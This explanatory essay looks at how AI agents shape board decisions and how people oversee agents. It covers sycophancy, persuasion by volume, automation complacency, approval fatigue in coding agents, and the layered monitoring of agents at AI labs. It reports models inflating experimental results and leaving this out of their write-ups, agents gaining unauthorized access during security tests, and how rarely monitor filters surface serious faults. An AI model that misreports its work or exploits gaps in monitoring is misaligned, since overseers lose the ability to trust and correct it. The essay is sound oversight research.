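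AI agents that prepare board papers can control the agenda as fully as people who do the same work. An agent that turns 400 pages into a ten-page paper has to select, summarize and frame the material. If it tends to drop options with little data behind them, the board will rarely see a proposal to enter a new market, even though the agent has no specific bias against such proposals.

Some boards already use AI to prepare for meetings. In April, Lloyds Banking Group became the first company in Britain's FTSE 100 to acknowledge using an AI agent for board activities, according to *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026). Its executives and directors reportedly use the agent to plan agendas, do analysis before meetings and reduce human bias. Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund has given an AI board member called SKAI a vote, although the country's financial regulator says the appointment breaks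 the law. An agent that helps plan every agenda may influence a board more than one that casts a single vote among several.

### Slanted reports

An experiment by the research group Epoch AI shows that an agent's report can mislead without stating anything false. Epoch gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of processor time each and asked them to invent a better method for the later stages of training an AI model (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It then compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, after a correction for slower training, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

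Both models repeated almost identical training runs, which gave a useless method more chances to look good by luck. Both recognized in their transcripts that this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints," but mentioned them only in passing in its final write-up, and Sol left its reruns out. In their write-ups, both models also explained in detail how mechanisms that did very little worked, and they barely acknowledged the earlier work behind those mechanisms.

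Epoch's researchers noticed the omissions because they had the transcripts, knew the field and had a strong result to compare with. A director reading a ten-page paper has none of these. The experiment covered a single task, and Owen and Bye cannot say whether the models were cheating, confused or incoherent. But the omissions all made the work look more successful, and a division head's report to the board usually errs in the same direction.

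Language models also flatter their users, which researchers call sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that 11 models approved of users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did. The models found no fault with the writer in 51 percent of forum posts where other members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. In experiments with 1,604 people, flattering advice about personal quarrels made participants surer that they were right, and they rated it more highly and trusted it more. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites research in which models answering medical and mathematical questions switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 14.7 percent of cases after the user disagreed.

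Flattery does not necessarily lead to worse decisions. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, asked 1,500 people to make ten decisions each, such as how to invest or how much money to give away. They asked which way each person was leaning and then let some of them consult a chatbot. It offered 63 percent more arguments for the person's leaning than against it. Even so, people who had leaned in opposite directions made more similar choices with the chatbot than without it. On questions with a right answer, accuracy improved slightly. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82 percent expected the chatbot to push people further apart.

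Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that people expect some flattery, discount it and learn from the facts that remain. A version instructed to flatter more did less to bring people closer together, and participants found it less useful. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), a study of how people judge flattering AI, also notes that more agreement does not always bring more trust.

Results for managers are less encouraging. Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Research*, had nearly 300 managers and executives forecast the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia. Those who used ChatGPT became more optimistic, more confident and less accurate, while those who talked to colleagues became more cautious and more accurate. Forecasting a single share is a weak test, because one surprise in its price can make every optimist wrong. But the comparison with colleagues is relevant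 to a board, because directors who consult a chatbot may be doing so instead of talking to each other.

Directors can discount an AI's flattery only if they know whose opinion it reflects. A CEO who favors buying a rival might develop the case with an agent over several weeks. The resulting paper will probably lean her way, and directors who have learned to discount flattery of themselves may not think to do so when the AI is flattering her.

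### Persuasion by volume

A board paper also has to persuade, and AI is now better at persuading than most people who might write one. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, analyzed 18,978 written conversations, most of them about British policy questions. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing. They moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more. In a separate test, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to the best AI system raised the average gift by about 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, while talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence.

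The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it gives. It wrote almost 300 words at a time, nearly instantly, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Listeners were almost entirely unable to tell which persuaders were making false claims.

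Directors know more about their company than most survey participants know about policy, which may help a little. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among better-informed listeners and 7.0 among less-informed ones. The effect also faded, from 12.9 points right after the conversation to 1.9 five to ten months later, but that offers little protection to a board that votes the same afternoon.

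These results suggest limiting the length of board papers and allowing a few days between receiving a paper and voting on it, although the experiments tested conversations rather than documents. A strict page limit reduces the number of claims that can overwhelm the reader, but it also makes the writer omit more, which increases the writer's control over the agenda.

### How directors use AI

Corporate Board Member's *As Board AI Use Rises, Rules And Oversight Remain Scarce* reports that 82 percent of 104 surveyed directors of US public companies had used generative AI for board work in the previous six months, up from 66 percent in September 2025. About 30 percent had used it to summarize board papers. Fifty-four percent said their companies had no guidance on using AI for board work, and only 6 percent reported a formal policy for the board. According to Morrison (2026), in *AI*, directors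 in the same survey most often used AI to learn about unfamiliar technical topics, prepare for discussions, compare the company with its peers and summarize materials.

PwC found a lower figure, with 40 percent of directors using AI in their oversight role, up from 35 percent a year earlier. The wording may explain the gap, since using AI to look up a technical term is board work but not really oversight. NHH's *AI is in Norwegian boardrooms* reports that three-quarters of 777 board members in Norway said they used AI in some form. Companies often don't know whether their directors use AI. Most respondents to a survey of corporate governance professionals were unsure, according to Cooper and Morrison (2026) in *How boards are using AI today*.

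When a director uses a chatbot to summarize a 300-page board pack, the chatbot selects from material that management has already selected. The summary may leave out a warning that management put in a footnote on page 212. Directors who read the whole pack might still catch it, but a board divides its work, and each member may assume that someone else did the reading.

NHH's *AI in the Norwegian Boardroom* (2026) predicts a widening gap between the directors who use AI most and those who use it least. One enthusiast could end up interpreting the agents' work for the other directors, who would then depend on that colleague much as they depend on managers. Boards may also overrate their understanding of AI. In BCG's *CEOs and Boards Are Aligned on AI in Theory* (2026), a survey of 625 leaders, boards were confident in their understanding, but CEOs were less convinced.

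### The agent, its supplier or the CEO

An agent could steer a board without anyone intending it. If its summaries consistently favored projects that are easy to measure, the company would drift toward those projects over a few years. A board could detect this by occasionally asking people to prepare the same paper from the original records and comparing the two versions, but this would require people who still knew how to prepare one.

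The company that supplies the agent has more obvious interests. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that suppliers of persuasive AI could gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if everyone had equal access to the technology. In a boardroom, an agent might present every cost-cutting plan fairly except the plan to use fewer agents. Nothing in the study shows a supplier doing this, but the possibility is worth taking seriously because one adjustment to a popular model could tilt board papers at thousands of companies without looking unusual at any of them.

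Executives already have the motives Bebchuk and Fried described, and agents give them better tools. A CEO who once needed a consultant to find flattering pay comparisons can have an agent run 200 overnight, then show the board the three most flattering. Birchall reports that some executives are experimenting with digital replicas of colleagues to rehearse difficult board discussions. Rehearsing is legitimate, but a CEO who has tried 50 versions of a proposal on a simulated board, and kept the one that met the fewest objections, has a large advantage over directors who spend five hours a week on the company. For now, capture by an executive is more likely than capture by the agent or its supplier, because executives already have the motive and can do it without a hidden fault in the software.

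These possibilities call for different defenses. Replacing the supplier would not stop a CEO who steers the board through the agent's instructions, and the agent's own tendencies would remain under a new CEO. A CEO could also control what the directors see while being steered herself, because she relies on the same agents for her own picture of the company.

### Seeing past middle managers

Agents could also give executives better information. News from a warehouse normally reaches the CEO through a supervisor, a site manager, a regional manager and a division head, and each may be reluctant to pass on bad news. If each passes on 80 percent of the bad news they receive, about 41 percent reaches the CEO. An agent could bypass all four people by reading the warehouse's own records.

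The same applies to a board and its CEO. Adams and Ferreira's directors cannot punish the CEO's silence because they don't know what to ask for, and an agent could help them find out. Birchall quotes Joanne McEnteggart of the fund-services firm IQ-EQ as saying that a director she has known for years now asks questions they would never have asked. At one company that makes many acquisitions, a director has AI argue against every deal. One CEO has it play an activist investor. Both uses give a board a developed case against the only proposal in front of it, which the Israeli directors almost never had.

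This argument is strongest while people and machines still record events independently of the agents. The Next Web's *Harvard Business Review warns AI ‘workslop’ is rotting companies from the inside* describes a loop in which poor AI-written work degrades the information companies rely on. If agents write the incident reports, customer notes and stock forecasts, a CEO who looks beyond what her managers tell her will find summaries by other agents. Some knowledge is never recorded, such as a foreman's doubts about a supplier's new owner.

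Middle managers distort information in different directions. If a production head hides a delay, a sales head whose customers are waiting may expose it. Replacing both with one agent removes their self-interest, but also their reason to report on each other. Executives would therefore gain most by using agents to check managers' reports while keeping enough managers to contradict the agents.

### A second source of information

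The obvious remedy for capture is for the board to get information that doesn't pass through the party it supervises. It could hire a second AI adviser from another supplier and ask it what the first one left out. This would help against bias specific to one supplier or model. In the furniture maker's vote, a second adviser could put online sales back on the agenda. The result would still depend on the order of voting, because each option loses to another, but the directors would know that they disagreed and could choose the order themselves.

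A second adviser helps much less if it reads the same material as the first. If each adviser misses one serious problem in ten, independently of the other, both will miss only 1 percent. If half of each adviser's misses occur because management's data omits the problem, both will miss more than 5 percent, even if they use very different models. The second adviser therefore needs its own access to bank records, customer complaints and staff. It also needs to take its instructions from the board, since Bebchuk and Fried found that even pay consultants from outside the company helped the executives whose pay they advised on.

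Based on Adams and Ferreira's model, closer supervision could make a CEO more guarded, and she might stop writing down her doubts if she knew the board's agent would read them. Their solution is to separate advice from monitoring, which could work here if an audit committee ran the independent channel and other directors helped with strategy. Directors also have a small legal reason not to look for warnings, because under the duty of oversight, a board that has seen a warning is more exposed to liability than one that never received it.

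The closest existing example comes from the companies that build the agents. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that the company had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organizations publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

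In its October 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR wrote that examples withheld from the public made the company's monitoring look weaker than the published evidence suggested. Anyone relying only on the published evidence would have been too confident in the monitoring, as directors can be when they see only what management puts in the board papers.

The arrangement is still weaker than bank supervision, because each company decides whom to admit and on what terms. It also covers the safety of AI models rather than the advice those models give to customers. A furniture maker could copy the idea by giving an outside examiner access to its agents' instructions and logs. The examiner would have a duty to report to the board and would not need the CEO's approval. The company would have to pay for this every year, and most checks would find nothing wrong. The assessors at Anthropic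 and OpenAI may help the furniture maker choose a supplier, but they won't find out whether its CEO told an agent to leave online sales off the agenda.

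## Why people stop checking a system that is usually right

Most reviews of a good AI agent find nothing wrong, whether outside examiners or the company's own managers do them. After enough of these reviews, people look less closely. Psychologists call this automation complacency, and they studied it in control rooms and cockpits long before companies had AI agents.

### Control rooms and cockpits

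By the early 1980s, computers ran many industrial plants while an operator sat by in case something went wrong. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explained why people are bad at this kind of monitoring. Laboratory studies had found that even a highly motivated person cannot pay attention to a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm can replace the constant watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails, and an operator who has seen it work for years probably won't. Operators were commonly made to keep a log to hold their attention, but Bainbridge objected that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

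Bainbridge also described the circular problem that Kolt discusses, in which people have to check a system that was installed because it outperforms them. The operator can't keep up with the computer's decisions and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge called making that judgment "an impossible task" if the plant installed the computer because human judgment wasn't good enough.

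Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it, so nobody sees the trend until it is out of control. An AI sales agent that meets its targets by giving slightly larger discounts each month could hide falling demand. Bainbridge advised that automatic systems should fail obviously.

Ten years later, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested the effect on 40 people in a simple flight simulator. Over four 30-minute sessions, participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine looked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant detection rate were substantially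 worse than the others at noticing malfunctions the routine missed.

When participants only had to monitor, they caught failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. They became complacent when they had other tasks to do, as executives always have. A full-time checker might do better, although the sessions lasted only about as long as Bainbridge thought anyone could keep watching.

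Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research on complacency and automation bias in 2010. They found complacency in experts as well as beginners, mainly when other tasks competed for their attention, and concluded that simple practice does not cure it. Their conclusions about automation bias were similar. Neither training nor instructions prevented it, and it affected teams as well as individuals. They saw attention as central to both problems.

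A chief financial officer is complacent if they never open the agent's valuation of a rival. They show automation bias if they open it, see that the rival's biggest customer is about to leave, and still approve buying the company because the agent rated the purchase safe. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) also distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the system did not flag. Boards may be more exposed to omissions, because a missing warning, unlike a bad recommendation, gives directors nothing to challenge.

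The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that automation bias persists with new AI tools, and that its size seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

### When skimming is a reasonable choice

Checking less is sometimes sensible. Suppose AI agents send an executive 1,000 proposals a year, and five are seriously wrong. She catches four of the five errors if she reads each proposal for 30 minutes, but only one if she skims each for three minutes. The last row of the table assumes that three of the five errors are in the 100 largest proposals and that she catches errors equally well in large and small proposals.

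| How she reviews the proposals | Hours a year | Errors caught, on average | Errors missed, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads all 1,000 | 500 | 4 | 1 |
| Skims all 1,000 | 50 | 1 | 4 |
| Reads the 100 largest and skims the rest | 95 | 2.8 | 2.2 |

Reading everything takes 450 more hours than skimming and catches three more errors, so each extra error takes 150 hours to find. If the executive's time is worth $200 an hour, finding each one costs $30,000. She should skim if a serious error usually costs the company $10,000, and read everything if it usually costs $1 million. But she can't know the usual cost until she has seen enough errors, and one of them might ruin the company. Skimming could look like the right policy for nine years before a disastrous error in the tenth.

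A better agent makes it harder to justify reading its proposals carefully, as in Aghion and Tirole's model. If only one proposal in 1,000 were seriously wrong, catching each extra error would take 750 hours.

Skimming also distorts the evidence she would use to decide whether to read more carefully. She finds one error a year, so she may conclude that the agent makes one serious error in 1,000 proposals, when it makes five. She would then calculate that careful reading takes 750 hours per extra error found, instead of 150, and go on skimming. Each year without a disaster would seem to confirm her decision.

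### Recruiters, executives and doctors

An experiment from before ChatGPT suggests that professionals put in less effort when they have better AI. In 2022 Fabrizio Dell'Acqua reported on 181 recruiters who assessed 44 job applications for mathematical ability. Some had a good AI, some a worse one and some none. The recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each application and were less accurate than those with the worse AI. This fits the argument by Athey and colleagues that a company might gain from a less reliable AI if it keeps employees alert. But the result depends on how good the AI is, because a recruiter who copied an AI that was right nearly every time would be more accurate than a diligent colleague.

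Consulting a chatbot can change a judgment that someone has already made. In a 2025 experiment by Parra-Moyano and colleagues, managers saw a recent chart of Nvidia's share price and privately forecast the price a month ahead. Those randomly assigned to use ChatGPT then raised their forecasts by about $5.11 on average, while those who talked to colleagues lowered theirs by about $2.20, according to Çelebi (2025), in *AI made executives worse at stock picking*. The ChatGPT users also gave forecasts with decimals more often, which the researchers treated as a sign of overconfidence.

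The change is in the same direction as the biases that Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) found in language models in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* The models extended price trends too far, and their forecasts were too optimistic and their ranges too narrow. The managers therefore seem to have absorbed the model's bias. However, this version of ChatGPT had no live market data. Its users were also told not to talk to anyone, so the experiment doesn't show how managers would do with both a chatbot and colleagues.

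*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) asked pathologists to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in tissue samples, both before and after seeing an AI's estimate, and looked at whether they put each sample above or below 25 percent. In 560 assessments with AI, the pathologists changed sides to agree with it 67 times, correcting a mistake in 29 cases and abandoning a correct answer in 38. Time pressure did not make the harmful changes more frequent, but it made the pathologists' estimates less accurate.

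The harmful changes come to about 7 percent of all the assessments, a total that includes cases in which the AI was right or agreed with the expert. The rate must have been higher among cases where a wrong AI contradicted a correct expert, and that rate matters more to a company that relies on people to stop an agent's mistakes.

### People supervising agents

Supervising an agent differs from weighing a single piece of advice because the agent delivers finished work, which may contain a mistake anywhere. *Looks Fine to Me* studied this kind of supervision with 36 people, mostly programmers of intermediate skill, who each used a coding agent for six short tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, and in two others it had a defect that made an automatic check fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two, it had a "silent" defect that passed the check. Participants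 knew that the check covered only basic functions and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result. Their confidence gave almost no warning of a missed defect, since in 79 percent of those cases they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time was a better guide. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes when they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes when they did not. Those who succeeded also spent more of their time without typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. A manager who measures reviewers by clicks and comments could therefore reward those who miss more defects.

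Advanced programmers resolved 57 percent of the silent defects and beginners resolved 17 percent, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. People who often delegated long tasks to AI did no better than those who rarely did. If the same holds in companies, an executive who has supervised agents for years but knows little about the business may be a poor judge of the agents' work.

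A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small, and overall participants did about equally well before and after a visible failure. The pattern is still worth testing in companies, where hundreds of correct proposals may separate one mistake from the next.

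*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three studies on making the work of a computer-operating agent easier to check. People given a detailed list of the agent's steps missed small but important errors. The researchers then designed an interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and became more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. A company that relied on users' opinions of the interface might therefore have wrongly concluded that it had solved the problem.

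### What users of coding agents approve

Coding agents provide the best public data on how people supervise AI agents at work. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long prompted users to approve each command before it ran. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of these requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue," in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

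The 97 percent approval rate for commands doesn't prove fatigue, because careful users would approve just as many if 97 percent of the commands were harmless. When Claude Code presents a plan for approval, users reject it 39 percent of the time. They may reject more plans because a plan can be safe and still not be what they want, but the difference suggests that people use their judgment when a decision seems to need it. Similarly, a board might argue over a five-year plan but approve the monthly purchases that carry it out with little debate.

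Many users have stopped approving commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with approvals switched off. As of June 2026, half of the command-line version's active users had written a rule that approves certain commands in advance, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Someone who looked only at the product's original settings would have thought a person was approving every command.

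Anthropic then measured how well people catch a dangerous command. It paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks and, partway through, changed the text of one approval request to show a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

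The decline looks like complacency, though the testers who reached 50 requests may have been the fastest clickers from the start. Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, since people missed about five out of six even early on. The testers also had less reason to be careful than an employee would, because they worked in an artificial environment where a mistake would not harm their own files. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, because its customers get more work out of an agent that interrupts them less.

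An automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands, and in August 2026 Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on most of its plans. The software developer Simon Willison agreed that this was better than constantly asking people for approval, but noted that 11 percent of the dangerous commands still got through. Anthropic continues to recommend that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. Its experiment provides little evidence of how well they would do that, because the people in it were clicking through routine requests.

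### Experienced users

People might also approve fewer actions because they are using their attention better. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for newer users. A turn is the stretch of work between an instruction and the agent's next stop. Anthropic concludes that experienced users may have moved from approving every step to intervening when something needs correction, rather than giving up oversight.

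This is plausible, and it is how good managers treat staff they trust. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more skeptical, emphasizing that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Some of the increase may not reflect closer supervision. Someone who has switched approvals off has to interrupt to stop a bad command that they could otherwise have rejected when asked. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been unusual from the start.

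The interruption figures also don't measure how many mistakes users missed. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32 percent, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, but 17 percent of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. To find out whether experienced users direct their attention better, researchers would have to give new and experienced users work with the same planted errors and compare how many each group caught. *Looks Fine to Me* came close to doing this and found no advantage for people with more experience of agents.

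Anthropic's data on other companies' agents are harder to reconcile with the idea that people focus their attention where it is most needed. People were involved in some way in 87 percent of the actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on highly complex ones. Anthropic explains that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that experienced users may take on more of the complex tasks. Both explanations make sense, but people were still least involved where mistakes would be hardest to spot afterwards. Only 0.8 percent of actions appeared irreversible, which limits the damage for now.

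### When people trust a good system too little

People also reject automation that works. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night or the operators would switch it to manual control. She also cites a 1980 study in which a computer aid made performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their workload. In 2015 the psychologists Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named this tendency "algorithm aversion." Their participants lost confidence in a forecasting program after seeing it make mistakes, even when it had outperformed a human forecaster. *Intelligent AI Delegation* also notes that people quickly lose trust in automation after an unexpected error.

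*AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomized trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnoses compared with conventional resources, although GPT-4 performed strongly by itself. The doctors may have passed over good advice. An executive who overrules a good agent out of habit causes the same kind of loss, which is harder to notice than a bad approval because nobody learns what the rejected proposal would have earned.

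Automation bias may also be weaker among people who know and care about the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited people through Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks and gave them problems they had no stake in, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no automation bias used experts doing realistic work. Three of the nine that found it also used experts doing realistic work, but their evidence for it was much weaker.

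This is encouraging for a CFO checking a valuation, and it gives some reason to expect employees to do somewhat better than Anthropic's paid testers. It is less reassuring for outside directors, who have a stake in the company but spend only a few hours a week on it and often know little about the subject. Expertise does not always prevent the problem either, since AI led the pathologists to abandon correct answers even though they were experts.

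### Varied reliability and planted errors

The 1993 experiment suggests that people pay more attention when a system's reliability changes. But few companies would make an agent worse on purpose, and Bainbridge warned that artificially raising a computer's failure rate would make operators distrust it. Operators might then do the work themselves, as in the 1980 study, and the company would lose most of the benefit of automating.

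Planted errors partly avoid this drawback. Someone inserts a false proposal among the real ones and withdraws it before it takes effect, even if the reviewer approves it. Airports do this with security screeners by occasionally adding the image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag.

Planted errors are especially useful for measuring how many errors a reviewer misses. Suppose the executive who skims 1,000 proposals also receives 20 planted errors over the year and catches four. She catches about 20 percent of errors, so the one real error she found suggests that the agent made about five serious errors that year, not one as she believed. With only 20 planted errors the estimate is rough, but it is far better than judging the agent by the mistakes she happened to notice. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) similarly recommends that companies treat the quality of oversight as something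 they can measure.

The evidence that planted errors make people more careful is weaker. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants resolved 28 percent of silent defects in the first three tasks and 51 percent in the last three, after seeing how their earlier work had turned out. But every participant received this feedback, so practice could explain the improvement. If seeing a failure stops making people more careful after one correct task, 20 planted errors among 1,000 proposals would be too few to keep anyone alert, and adding many more would waste time and create distrust.

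The planted errors must also resemble real ones. An executive who learns to spot misplaced decimal points may still not notice when an agent leaves out the best option. The person who designs the errors needs to know the business well, and the executive shouldn't know when to expect them.

### Recording a judgment first

*Trusting the Tool* reports that people are less likely to rely on AI uncritically if they have to decide before seeing its recommendation. This doesn't fully protect them. The pathologists and the managers who forecast Nvidia's share price had all recorded a judgment first, and the AI still misled many of them. The physician trials are also mixed on the best order. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 trial in which doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they used it for a first or a second opinion.

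A recorded judgment also leaves evidence. Without the pathologists' first estimates, no one would know that following the AI did more harm than good in the cases where they changed sides. A board could collect similar evidence by having each director write down a value for an acquisition before opening the agent's valuation, then comparing both with the result a few years later. This is practical for four acquisitions a year but not for 1,000 proposals, because forming an independent judgment takes at least as long as reading a proposal carefully.

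Asking the agent to explain itself takes less effort but is less reliable. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when they make checking the answer easier than solving the problem alone. For a sales forecast, a link to the signed contract behind it would do this, but three fluent paragraphs on why the forecast is sound would not. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment in which visual explanations failed to protect doctors from biased AI advice.

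### Moving attention before and after the work

If people cannot usefully review every action, they can concentrate on setting the rules and inspecting the results. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* gives the example of an agent that handles dozens of a research leader's messages an hour. Approving each reply would defeat the purpose of having the agent, but if she looked only at overall patterns, she could miss a breach of confidence. The paper proposes that she decide in advance on the agent's rules and values and on when it should interrupt her to consult her. Afterwards, she would inspect its records and justifications and revise the rules.

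Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, finds that steering an agent beforehand, watching it live and auditing it afterwards are each necessary but limited. A small mistake can spread quickly because agents act fast and across many systems. By the time an audit finds a wrong supplier code, the agent may have used it in hundreds of orders.

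In the example of the 1,000 proposals, a simple rule would be to read the 100 largest and skim the rest. This takes only 45 more hours than skimming everything and catches 1.8 more errors on average, which works out to 25 hours per additional error. The rule takes far less time per additional error than reading everything, but it depends on the serious errors being mostly in large proposals. An agent that learned the size cutoff, or split purchases into smaller orders for convenience, could make the rule much less effective.

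Random checks of the smaller proposals work poorly for rare errors. If the executive also read 50 of the other 900 proposals carefully, she would spend about 25 hours and have roughly a 9 percent chance of catching one of the two serious errors in those 900. Random checks are much better at finding a fault that repeats. If an agent had priced every order slightly too low for two years, she could find the fault in almost any 50 orders by comparing their prices with the ones she had meant to charge.

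## What happens to review when AI agents check other AI agents

An executive can check 50 orders against the prices she meant to charge, but a company whose agents finish thousands of tasks a day needs far more checking than its managers can do. It will usually give the extra checking to other agents. Some agents do the work, others flag whatever looks wrong, others sort and summarize the flags, and people see the small share that remains. What an executive learns about the company depends on how well the checking and summarizing agents choose what to pass on.

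AI laboratories have taken this arrangement furthest. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI testing organization Apollo Research, finds that agents already do most of the work of AI development and most of the review of that work, while people still make the main decisions.

### From 100,000 flags to 50 readings

In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development that month, up from less than 1 percent in February. Claude did none of the measured work entirely alone. When it "led" a task, it completed most of the work from a general request while people supervised it, corrected it and approved the result.

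Anthropic used Claude to estimate that Claude leads 26 percent of the company's internal AI research and development work. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company collected about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents. Claude investigated how much AI contributed to each type of task, and a separate Claude model graded the level of automation. A consistent bias in the grading would distort the estimated level of automation more than its change over time. Still, the measurement of how much Anthropic has delegated to Claude depends partly on Claude's own assessments.

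The company's oversight of its agents has four layers.

1. An automated monitor checks actions before they run and can block them. In August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion actions, or over 21,000 in the month.
2. Another automated monitor reads transcripts, the records of what agents wrote and did, after the work is finished. It flags one or two in every thousand, about 100,000 a week.
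3. AI systems filter and summarize the flagged transcripts.
4. People review about 50 of the most serious ones each week.

Anthropic doesn't publish the total number of transcripts, but Pistillo and colleagues estimate it from the flags. The 100,000 weekly flags cover one to two in every thousand transcripts, which implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. People review only one flag in 2,000, or about 50 a week, which is roughly one in every one to two million transcripts. The other 99,950 or so flagged transcripts never reach a person.

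The share may be larger at OpenAI. Figures OpenAI published in March 2026 imply that between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 of its agents' internal coding sessions went on to further review.

These numbers cover only dedicated safety review, and Anthropic's cover only the internal platform it uses most. They leave out engineers who check Claude's work when they use it, for example by running a program and finding that it crashes. Pistillo and colleagues blur this distinction when they write in their summary that people review less than 0.01 percent of agent activity. But engineers mainly check whether the program works, while safety reviewers look for problems such as an agent exceeding its permissions. One laboratory has also acknowledged that its teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

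### What 50 transcripts can reveal

The fraction of transcripts that people read matters less than it seems, even if it is only one in a million. Suppose people picked 50 transcripts at random each week.

| How often a fault occurs | Chance that the week's 50 include it | Average wait to see it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 transcripts | 92% | Less than a week |
| 1 in 1,000 transcripts | 5% | 20 weeks |
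| 1 in 1 million transcripts | 0.005% | About 380 years |

Reading 50 randomly chosen transcripts is usually enough to find a fault that occurs in one of every 20, whether the company produces 10,000 transcripts or 100 million. A poll of 1,000 voters works for a large country for the same reason. The method fails for faults that are rare but so severe that a single one matters.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. The tests should have had no internet connection, but a setup error had left the models connected. Anthropic eventually searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious. If each of the four filled one transcript, a person reading 50 random transcripts a week would have had about a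 1 in 46,000 chance of seeing any of them in a year.

To find something that rare, Anthropic's large search first used an automated scan to reduce the 481 million transcripts to 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. An earlier AI-run search had missed a set of transcripts that included the fourth incident. Anthropic noticed them only while assembling records to share with METR in response to an outside request. The larger search found all four incidents again, which is some evidence that it worked, although Anthropic already knew what those four looked like.

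People also learn little about what a filter misses by reading only what it flags. If the 50 most serious flagged transcripts turn out to be harmless, there may be nothing worse, or the monitors may be missing it. To find out, people have to read some transcripts that no monitor flagged. Suppose a laboratory read 25 of these a week for a year and found nothing wrong. At 95 percent confidence, up to about 0.23 percent of the unflagged transcripts could still be faulty. With at least 50 million transcripts a week, that could mean more than 100,000 faulty ones weekly.

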